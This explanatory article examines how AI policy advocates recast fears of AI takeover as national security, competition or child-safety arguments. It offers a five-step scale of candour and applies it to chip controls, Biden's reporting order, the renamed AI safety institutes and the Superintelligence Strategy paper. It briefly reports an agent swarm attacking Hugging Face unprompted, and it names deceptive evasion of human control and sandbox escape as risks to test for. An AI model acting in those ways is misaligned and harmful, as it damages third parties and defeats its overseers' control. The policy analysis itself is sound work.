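# Recasting extinction-level AI concerns as national security, competition or consumer protection in policy work

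## What does it mean to recast an extinction-level concern in policy work?

In AI policy, to recast a concern is to argue for a measure on grounds other than the worry that mainly motivates the speaker. For example, an adviser's greatest fear may be that advanced AI systems will take over and nobody will be able to stop them. In a half-hour meeting with a Senate staffer, she seeks the senator's support for mandatory testing of the most capable models. She talks about bioweapons, arguing that a model that could walk a novice through making a pathogen should have to pass a test before its developer releases it. She believes this, but it isn't her main motive, and she leaves without mentioning takeover.

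Some people would call that ordinary tact, and others a hidden agenda. Which description fits better depends largely on facts the sketch leaves out, such as whether she would still want the test if bioweapons were the only danger, and what she would say if the staffer asked what worries her most.

### The fear and the accepted frames

The adviser's extinction-level concern is the belief that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. People in the field also call this existential risk, or "x-risk". They most often have in mind loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI. Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*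 that this process has begun across the industry and, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control what they are building.

Loss of control is one of several dangers from AI. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* lists three from an essay Amodei published in January 2026: AI seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals creating bioweapons. The adviser fears that AI will seize power but talks about bioweapons. The two concerns are similar in that an engineered pandemic could also kill on an enormous scale. Chatbots and teenagers would have been a topic much further from what she fears.

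The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Whether the fear is justified has limited bearing on the question of honesty, since people can be candid or deceptive about a fear whether or not it is well founded.

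An accepted frame is a way of presenting an issue that the audience already treats as its business. Five of them recur in AI policy:

- national security, which takes in cyberattacks, weapons and the theft of AI models by foreign states
- competition with China
- child safety, mostly a matter of what chatbots say to minors
- jobs
- consumer protection, meaning products that deceive or injure the people who use them

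National security, competition and consumer protection already have officials and legislators who work on them, but extinction does not, which is a practical obstacle in Congress. Akash, an AI policy worker, explained in the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue by Akash and hath, that a bill normally has to get through a committee before the full House or Senate can vote on it, and that there is no committee for AI. Someone therefore has to present the bill as a matter for an existing committee.

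The public's priorities are another reason to recast extinction-level concerns. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

### Who does the work, and what they owe their listeners

The adviser could hold any of several jobs, and people would expect a different degree of openness from her in each.

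An agency official writes on behalf of the government. When an agency makes a rule, it has to publish its reasons, and courts can examine them. An official who justifies a rule by citing the risk of bioweapons, but is acting on a fear of AI takeover, therefore has a legal problem as well as a moral one.

Congressional staff owe their candour first to the member they serve. A legislative assistant may draft a speech on child safety for a senator who cares about the issue, and nobody assumes the speech reflects the assistant's own views. It is harder to defend an assistant who hides from the senator what they hope a bill will achieve.

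Placed fellows work in a government office but are paid by an outside programme. Akash and hath rank fellows at the bottom of a congressional office, alongside interns, but Akash says some offices trust a fellow as their expert on a subject. In such an office, the member of Congress may be relying on one person's sense of which AI dangers matter, and that person's position depends on a funder with its own views.

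Think-tank analysts' influence depends on their reputation for independence. A commenter on Akash and hath's dialogue observed that these analysts have no power themselves, but that congressional offices often call on them to help write bills. Readers assume that an analyst's report contains the reasoning that led to its conclusion. If the analyst reached the conclusion for reasons the report leaves out, readers can't check those reasons.

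Open advocates declare their cause from the start. PauseAI, for example, is an activist group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Its *US Lobby Guide* gives volunteers a sample script for meetings with lawmakers, in which they tell the staffer that future AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. Advocates still must not lie about facts, but nobody expects a balanced survey from them, and a staffer who knows what they want can discount their claims accordingly.

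Much of the money behind this work comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reason. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) recounts how EA grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, with early causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. AI safety became a major cause for its "longtermists", who prioritize protecting future generations from catastrophe. The movement's main funder of AI work is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, which created a pipeline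 of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. EA and AI safety overlap but are distinct. Akash met many of the people in Washington working to avert an AI catastrophe, and found that some considered themselves effective altruists and many did not.

### A scale from translation to denial

Policy workers who recast extinction-level concerns differ in how far their words depart from what they believe. The five-step scale below runs from most to least candid. The examples for steps 1 and 2 are real, and those for steps 3 to 5 are variations on the invented adviser.

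1. The same concern in other words. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control, told an audience of video makers that people outside the field do not understand a phrase like "recursive self-improvement". So he tells strangers in bars and airports that he thinks we might all die. The vocabulary is new to the field and the claim is the one he makes to colleagues. When a policy worker does this for an official, and also ties the advice to that official's own priorities, it is audience translation.
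2. A true but secondary reason given first. John Sherman, who runs a group called the AI Risk Network, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that existential risk is his primary concern, but that advocates must take "side roads" to reach it. By side roads he means what people already worry about, such as their children and the data centre going up nearby.
3. Silence about the main reason. The adviser makes her case on bioweapons and never raises takeover. This is omission: she does not volunteer a belief, but she has not denied it either.
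4. A reason the speaker does not believe. Suppose the adviser thinks that existing safeguards already deal with bioweapons and that her test would add nothing. She makes the bioweapons argument anyway, because it works on senators.
5. Denial of the main reason when asked. The staffer wants to know whether this is really about robots taking over, and she says no.

Few people object to step 1, and nearly everyone condemns steps 4 and 5. The disagreement is over steps 2 and 3, especially whether the silence at step 3 is misleading.

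A real conversation can span more than one of these steps. Akash held some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He introduced his subject as "global security risks from advanced AI", a phrase that could include extinction without startling anyone. Staffers often asked about extinction themselves, and once the center had published its short statement on extinction risk, he cited it in the meetings. He listed loss of control among other threats and rarely stressed it, though he says he did not hide it. His label for the subject belongs at step 1 and his handling of loss of control nearer to step 2. He never reached step 3, because a staffer who was listening would have heard every threat on the list, including loss of control.

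Dual-rationale advocacy, in which the speaker openly gives both the accepted reason and the extinction-level one, is an alternative outside this scale. Alon Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* describes a four-page briefing that Torres prepared for congressional offices. The briefing contains the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and a policy framework built on existing national security authorities, so a reader learns both what Torres fears and which powers the government could use.

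The scale covers only what a speaker says. Two further tests are about how the stated reason relates to the policy. The first, sufficiency, is whether the speaker would still support the policy if the stated reason were the only one. The second, fit, is whether that reason supports the same policy, with the same scope, as the unstated one. The adviser may pass on sufficiency, since testing whether a model helps with pathogens could be worth doing for its own sake. Fit is more doubtful. Fear of bioweapons is a reason to test what a model knows about biology and to block dangerous requests. Fear of takeover is a reason for other measures as well, such as limits on using AI to build more capable AI. If her bill contains such limits, she has given the staffer no reason for them.

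### Why advisers recast

Advocates have little time with staffers. PauseAI tells its volunteers to expect about thirty minutes with a staffer and to spend ten of them on the issue. Akash found that staffers were eager to learn about AI but had, by his rough estimate, a hundred other priorities, and many wanted basic facts, such as what a large language model is. Ten minutes is enough to explain that a chatbot might help a terrorist, but explaining why a machine might resist correction takes longer and invites more objections.

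Advisers also feared sounding like science fiction. According to Akash, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many people in the field believed that anyone who talked to policymakers about extinction would look crazy. He half expected that reaction in Washington but mostly did not get it. Some staffers told him they were already worried about AI like Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. More often, staffers agreed with him but did not act, and were glad that somebody else was thinking about the problem. He counted about four who cared a great deal and were in a position to help with legislation. These are one man's impressions, and he notes that staffers are polite to visitors, but they do suggest that advisers overestimated how much ridicule they would face.

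Much of the pressure came from colleagues. Akash describes a professional culture in Washington that discouraged him and his peers from saying plainly what they believed, and rewarded messages their audience would like. He grants that some people there would have lost influence by being fully direct, but he was still surprised by how strong the pressure was. When a reader asked for his list of threats, he replied in the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that he had drawn on an overview in which malicious use of AI felt "less speculative" than AI going rogue, which was a reason to talk about malicious use first. He has since changed his mind, and now favours explaining how AI that automates AI research could lead to sudden jumps in AI's abilities.

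An older motive, unrelated to ridicule, was the fear that public attention to superintelligent AI would set off a race to build it. Transformer reports that people in AI safety preferred for years to work quietly for this reason. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the danger to a wide readership, also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

### What changed in 2026

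By late 2026, the people building AI were saying publicly much of what the adviser had kept to herself. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They cited a "real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement had 1,134 signatories, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The count later reached 1,171 and included OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement does not mention extinction, but its central concern is loss of control, which Akash had included in 2023 only as one item in a list.

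Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which listed loss of control as a risk alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and called for slower gains in AI capability. He cited an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He thought a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could have done catastrophic damage. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

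President Trump responded within days, posting on 14 September that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He put the fear in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). Officials in his administration later attacked effective altruism by name.

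His position was less absolute in practice. Two weeks later, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-page voluntary accord on AI safety that provides for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. In a prospectus leaked the same week, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and set speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he rejected a general pause. He wrote about bioweapons and about losing control of a model in consecutive sentences, and gave no sign that he considered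 one concern more respectable than the other.

An adviser can hardly claim that AI takeover is too strange to mention when company chiefs discuss it in public and a prospectus lists it for investors. In parts of the executive branch, she now has a different reason to stay silent, because an official who voices the fear is contradicting the president. Some accepted frames are no longer safe either. Trump opposes limits on AI on the ground that they would help China, so anyone who argues for limits as a way to compete with China has to explain why he is wrong.

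## Which AI policies have been argued for in these other terms?

Since 2022, the US and British governments have cited national security or competition in adopting several AI policies that people with extinction-level concerns also support. Placing a policy on the five-step scale is harder than placing a person, because a policy has an official reason, usually in a public document, and many backers with their own reasons. For example, an official might restrict chip sales because she fears China's army, after lobbying by an analyst who fears AI takeover. The analyst may have recast his concern, but the official has not. His motive is also harder to document than her reason. The best evidence of motive is people's own statements, and there are few of these for most of the policies.

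### Chip export controls

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using such chips to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. One official added that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was using its supercomputers to track its own citizens, but none of the reasons given concerned AI escaping human control.

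At a briefing six days later, the bureau also described the rules in terms of competition. *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that officials linked them to a goal announced in September by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

Some supporters of the 2022 chip controls probably had another reason for backing them. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that many effective altruists favour chip controls because they believe badly managed AI could have apocalyptic consequences and because China lacks guardrails on its research. However, this is a newspaper's description of a movement, and the article quotes nobody who worked on the 2022 rules. It also reported that national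 security hawks back the same controls to limit China's military.

The Examiner's more specific evidence is about influence. Jason Matheny, who heads the large policy research organisation RAND, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls". He spoke a year after the first rules, so he may have meant later ones, and his remark does not show why RAND did the work. The Examiner also looked at the Horizon Institute, which places technology fellows in government with funding from Open Philanthropy and others. One fellow worked on "supporting export controls" at a House committee. Another, at the Bureau of Industry and Security itself, studied whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host office directs each fellow's work. A person close to the institute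 said some fellows are sceptical of the apocalyptic arguments.

This leaves no evidence that the officials who wrote the controls were recasting anything. A supporter who mainly feared loss of control but talked only about the Chinese army would be at step 3, and one who mentioned that fear after the army would be at step 2. The controls would also fit that fear poorly, because they slow AI development in one country, while a system that escapes control could come from anywhere, including the United States. They make sense as protection against takeover if American companies use their lead to proceed more carefully, but an official who wants the largest possible lead may not plan for it to be used that way.

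### The reporting duty for large training runs

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, October 2023) required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training plans, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

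Biden imposed the duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. In keeping with that law, the order's stated purpose was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence. This part of the order looks most like recasting, because the reports had little to do with supply. For example, companies had to disclose any tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself and spread. Whether a defence supply law can support such a duty is a legal question as well as a moral one.

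Yet the order also explicitly included loss of control. It defined the models it covered as those posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and gave three examples: making weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to build, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, described all three as potential national security risks in a commentary that CNAS (2023) published three days after the order. He called all three "somewhat speculative" and did not single out loss of control.

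The order therefore belongs at step 1. Biden and his staff used the vocabulary of national security, but they told companies and Congress that the dangers included models escaping human control. A hurried reader could still have missed this, because the order mentions loss of control only in its definitions. Its opening statement of purpose covers fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and national security.

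In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting duty regular, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* described quarterly reports intended to protect national security. The duty did not last, because President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

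Trump later introduced a different kind of government scrutiny as a cybersecurity measure. His June 2026 order, as explained in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and a classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. A model that hacks poorly but is good at deceiving its overseers could meet Biden's definition but not Trump's. Someone who fears loss of control but argues only from cybersecurity may therefore win early government access to a set of models that leaves out the ones they worry about.

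There is no sign that such people chose the cybersecurity framing in 2026. The administration had its own reasons to worry about hacking, and according to the Congressional Research Service, it had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Official documents also still mention control. In a memorandum that same week, Trump told national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "steerable, and controllable".

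### AI-assisted bioweapons

The invented adviser chose to focus on bioweapons. Akash, who briefed congressional staffers in 2023, has said he put malicious use first partly because it seemed less speculative than AI going rogue. A sceptic might conclude that people raise bioweapons as a more respectable substitute for their real concern, AI takeover.

The measures in Biden's order are evidence against that conclusion, at least for the people who drafted them. The White House told the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It commissioned a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity. The reporting requirement applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³ training operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The order also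 set up a system for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and required federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that took part.

Screening DNA orders helps a good deal against a terrorist with a chatbot but does little about an AI that evades control, unless the AI itself tries to obtain a pathogen. Anyone who used bioweapons only as cover for a fear of takeover would have had little reason to regulate DNA suppliers. These measures therefore pass the sufficiency test, because they suggest that the drafters would have acted on the biological danger alone.

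Officials who reject the fear of takeover have also kept working on weapons risks from AI. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a test that helps government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale produced it with the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The president whose administration runs the center calls AI takeover a hoax, so a hidden fear of takeover is unlikely to explain the center's work on chemical weapons.

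Individual advocates could still be recasting their concerns. Some people in the movement rank the dangers very unequally. A commenter on *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that the central question was how to stop AI from killing us and that other concerns, such as permanent totalitarianism, were "pretty secondary". The commenter stated this motive openly and did not describe telling officials anything different. An advocate with the same priorities who leads with bioweapons is at step 2, or at step 3 if takeover never comes up. Step 4 would require an advocate to argue from the biological danger while thinking it negligible, and nobody quoted here has admitted to doing that.

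### From "AI safety" to "AI security"

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, only the name changed, and it is worth checking whether the new name concealed anything about the work.

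Kyle was more open about loss of control in some documents than in others. The press release justified the new name with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and left out loss of control. On the same day, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he told defence officials that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that people had to avoid it "at all costs". Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated the reasons in the press release, then warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", citing an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

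Kyle made his announcement publicly in Munich, so he probably wasn't trying to hide anything. He also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" in the same speech, so he wasn't presenting himself as one of them. His speech belongs at step 1. The press release's list of dangers was true, but someone who read only the release would have had a narrower idea of what the institute does.

Kyle did remove bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit, saying that other programmes in his department were handling them. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of AI. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, was relaxed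 about the name but cared whether government testers would still look for faults in the AI itself as well as misuse by people. It argued that looking only at misuse would be like ignoring the safety of an airplane and worrying only about the pilot. The AI Security Institute now gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to include both faults and misuse.

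In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the department told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and did not mention loss of control. Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example, but in the same statement he promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards".

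Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the institute's continuing its "core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competitiveness. Both views had some support in 2025, since testing for weapons continued but the department's new list left out loss of control. Later events support Carvao's view on accountability. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The center had about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and had been renamed again, as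 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI.

Recasting a concern requires holding it, and neither Lutnick nor the department expressed this one. The American renaming is therefore better described as an administration dropping a subject, and it doesn't belong on the scale. Still, *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (Axios, 2025) reports that safety and security are hard to separate in practice. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration asking for more rigorous tests. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that they wanted agencies to look for security threats and for sandbox evasion, in which a model gets out of the isolated environment where its developers run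 it. The senators thereby put a form of loss of control back on the security list without renaming it.

### Would anyone be fooled?

Three days after Kyle's speech, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that relabelling would not work. He says that in 2023 safety advocates made their case to conservatives in terms of national security and to liberals in terms of restraining big technology companies. They could do so because few politicians knew much about AI or had taken sides. Leicht, who wants safety policy to succeed, is fairly direct about advocates fitting their message to the listener, but he names nobody and does not claim that they disbelieved what they were saying.

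By 2025, he argues, people saw AI safety as Biden-era technology regulation, and a quick web search would show which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a bitterly contested California AI bill. He imagines a "Paulus, head of AI security" who goes to Congress to argue for limits on openly released models and to warn about loss of control. Staffers soon notice his resemblance to "Saulus, head of AI safety", who had been making the same requests for years. They ask him how security differs from safety, and he can't easily tell them that "security" sounds better to Republicans.

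Leicht argues that the renaming would fail, but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He wants safety advocates to change their agenda first and then use the new name to announce the change. He asks which of their 2023 demands they would give up. Many of them worry, for instance, that treating AI as a security matter will feed an arms race, which he finds hard to reconcile with calling themselves security advocates. In his view, adding secure data centres and tough export controls to the old list had not removed the political baggage.

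This is close to the test of fit. If Paulus wants exactly what Saulus wanted and the security argument supports all of it, he should be able to show how. If the argument supports only part of it, he is relying on listeners not to check.

One reader of Leicht's essay offered Paulus a better answer. The reader defined safety as concern with the harm we might do to others, and security as concern with the harm they might do to us. On this view, an AI that slips out of human control is a threat to states in its own right, so defence officials should treat it as a potential adversary. Someone who believes this can make a security argument that includes loss of control, and need not conceal the old agenda behind the new one. Another reader recalled the American scientists who sought a nuclear test ban in the 1950s. They had moral motives, but found that they had to endorse the nuclear deterrent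 before policymakers would listen, so the frame changed what they could argue.

Events since then have partly supported Leicht. Trump officials learned to recognise effective altruists and attacked them by name. But in 2026 Trump, who had rescinded Biden's reporting duty, set up a government review of powerful new models, presented as a cybersecurity measure. Leicht had allowed that a new name could work if the agenda changed too, and it did, since the new scheme is voluntary and focuses on hacking.

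### *Superintelligence Strategy*

In March 2025, a month after the British renaming, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made loss of control part of a national security argument. It defined superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and discussed how states should deal with it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI.

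Their central idea is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and everyone's if it loses control. Rivals are in danger either way, so they have reason to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage may be enough to deter any state from trying to build superintelligence. The proposal also includes agreed rules for escalation, openness about AI facilities, and building data centres away from cities, to keep the standoff stable.

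Loss of control is a premise of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, so a reader who follows the argument has to consider it. That makes the paper dual-rationale advocacy, or close to it, even though its abstract mentions only "dominance" and "destabilizing" projects. The paper also does well on sufficiency, because a general who thinks takeover is nonsense still has reason to deter a rival from dominating the world with AI, and someone who fears only takeover has reason to deter the same project.

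The rest of the strategy is less closely tied to concerns about loss of control. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, by tracking chips and guarding model weights, and to make their own country more competitive, partly through AI-enhanced weapons and domestic chip factories. Loss of control is a reason to guard the most capable models, but not to build AI weapons, which many who fear it would see as an added danger. The case for those weapons and factories depends on competition, and Hendrycks and his co-authors make it openly.

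### Children, jobs and consumer harm

In 2025 and 2026, more of the public argument for AI regulation was about how chatbots affect children and how automation affects workers. Biden's 2023 executive order had already included protection for workers and consumers among its principles, but these concerns now had organised and well-funded supporters from outside the AI safety movement.

One example is the Alliance for a Better Future, which launched soon after the White House released a light-touch framework for AI regulation. As Axios reported in *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The alliance planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026 on lobbying and on advertisements featuring "parents, creators and workers". In its launch video, it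 asks whether we will control AI or AI will control us. That question fits a worry about technology companies and family life as well as it fits a fear of AI takeover. On this evidence, the alliance is not recasting concerns about extinction, since Axios reported nothing to suggest an unstated motive, and groups that campaign on family and sexual exploitation already have reason to object to what chatbots tell minors.

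The documented case is an individual, John Sherman, who told a publication about his tactic of using "side roads" to extinction risk. Sherman and a parents' group could support the same bill with the same argument, but only Sherman would be recasting a concern about extinction.

Leicht warned in 2025 against some such alliances, including with businesses that want protection from AI's effects on the labour market and environmentalists who oppose data centres. He called the victories they might bring "poisoned wins". He argued that if automation displaced workers anyway, the safety movement would be on record as having tried to hold it back, and opponents would bring up every unpopular clause in every bill it had supported. He listed "a precedent that might be leveraged in the future" among the temptations.

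For a supporter worried about extinction, the main benefit of a child safety law may be the precedent it sets. A rule that stops chatbots from flirting with thirteen-year-olds doesn't limit how powerful the next model can be or require that its developers be able to control it. The parents at the hearing want the rule for its own sake. A supporter who wants it mainly as a first step towards limits on AI development has a reason that the parents have not heard and that some of them might not share.

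## Who has alleged a hidden agenda, and what does the evidence show?

Since 2023, journalists, senators and Trump officials have alleged that people who fear extinction from AI are secretly steering government. Critics on the left have instead alleged that AI companies spread the fear to protect themselves. The accusers have documented money and careers in detail, but have found much less evidence of concealment.

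### The Horizon fellows

Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, brought the accusation to a wide audience in Washington. In late 2023 he began a series on nonprofits linked to AI safety and effective altruism, and on Open Philanthropy as the main funder of both, according to *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a reading list on the forum LessWrong. His October report was about technology fellows whom the Horizon Institute had placed in government with Open Philanthropy's money.

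*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the report for Fortune. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into AI regulation. His three main partners, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

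Bordelon wrote that the fellows had close ties to a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this would divert Congress from more immediate rules that would "tie the hands of tech firms". Bordelon's article raised suspicions that the fellows were both promoting a belief and serving an industry. Lazzaro stressed the link to industry and ended by warning about the commercial motives behind regulation.

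Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner quoted his complaint that the AI industry was inserting its own staffers into Congress, where they might write the laws for their field. His objection depends on counting Open Philanthropy as part of the industry, which had some basis because its funder Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. But a stake in an AI company and a fear of extinction are different motives, and they can conflict, since a law that slowed AI down to prevent takeover might well cost Anthropic's investors money.

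Politico also compared Horizon to a hypothetical nonprofit wing of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, that paid for Middle East policy fellows in congressional offices. TYT (2023), an online news programme, repeated the comparison. Most people would see a conflict of interest in that arrangement, even if every fellow were honest. Horizon's case was in one respect harder to spot, because any congressional office knows what AIPAC wants, but few would have known in 2023 what Open Philanthropy wanted.

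Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, replied that the fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policy goals. He said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows held diverse views on whether AI was an existential danger.

That is a good answer to the charge that Horizon sends out agents with instructions, but a weaker one to the suspicion that its pool of fellows leans one way, because a programme can attract like-minded people without screening for them. When Open Philanthropy advertised a technology policy fellowship under its own name, it said that managing the long-term effects of technologies such as AI was among its top priorities, and that it wanted people with an interest or expertise in those effects. A sceptic about AI takeover could have met that condition, though believers were probably more likely to apply.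 Still, the Washington Examiner reported that some of Horizon's fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against burdensome AI regulation. By its count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones.

### RAND and the chip rules

In December 2023, Bordelon reported that RAND had played a large part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Politico in a letter to RAND's head, Jason Matheny. He wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section requiring reports on large training runs (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

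Cruz noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI, and that Matheny sat on Horizon's board and on the five-member trust that oversees Anthropic. He concluded that the order's backers wanted to censor online speech and protect established AI companies. He did not accuse them of fearing extinction. He also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but its money came mainly from Moskovitz.

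If people at RAND did fear takeover, they did not keep the subject out of the order, which mentioned loss of control openly.

The Washington Examiner reported in 2025 that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and that Good Ventures, a foundation Moskovitz runs with his wife, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. The paper also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Banks could easily have wanted such a bill without a fellow's prompting, so the episode shows little more than an opportunity for influence.

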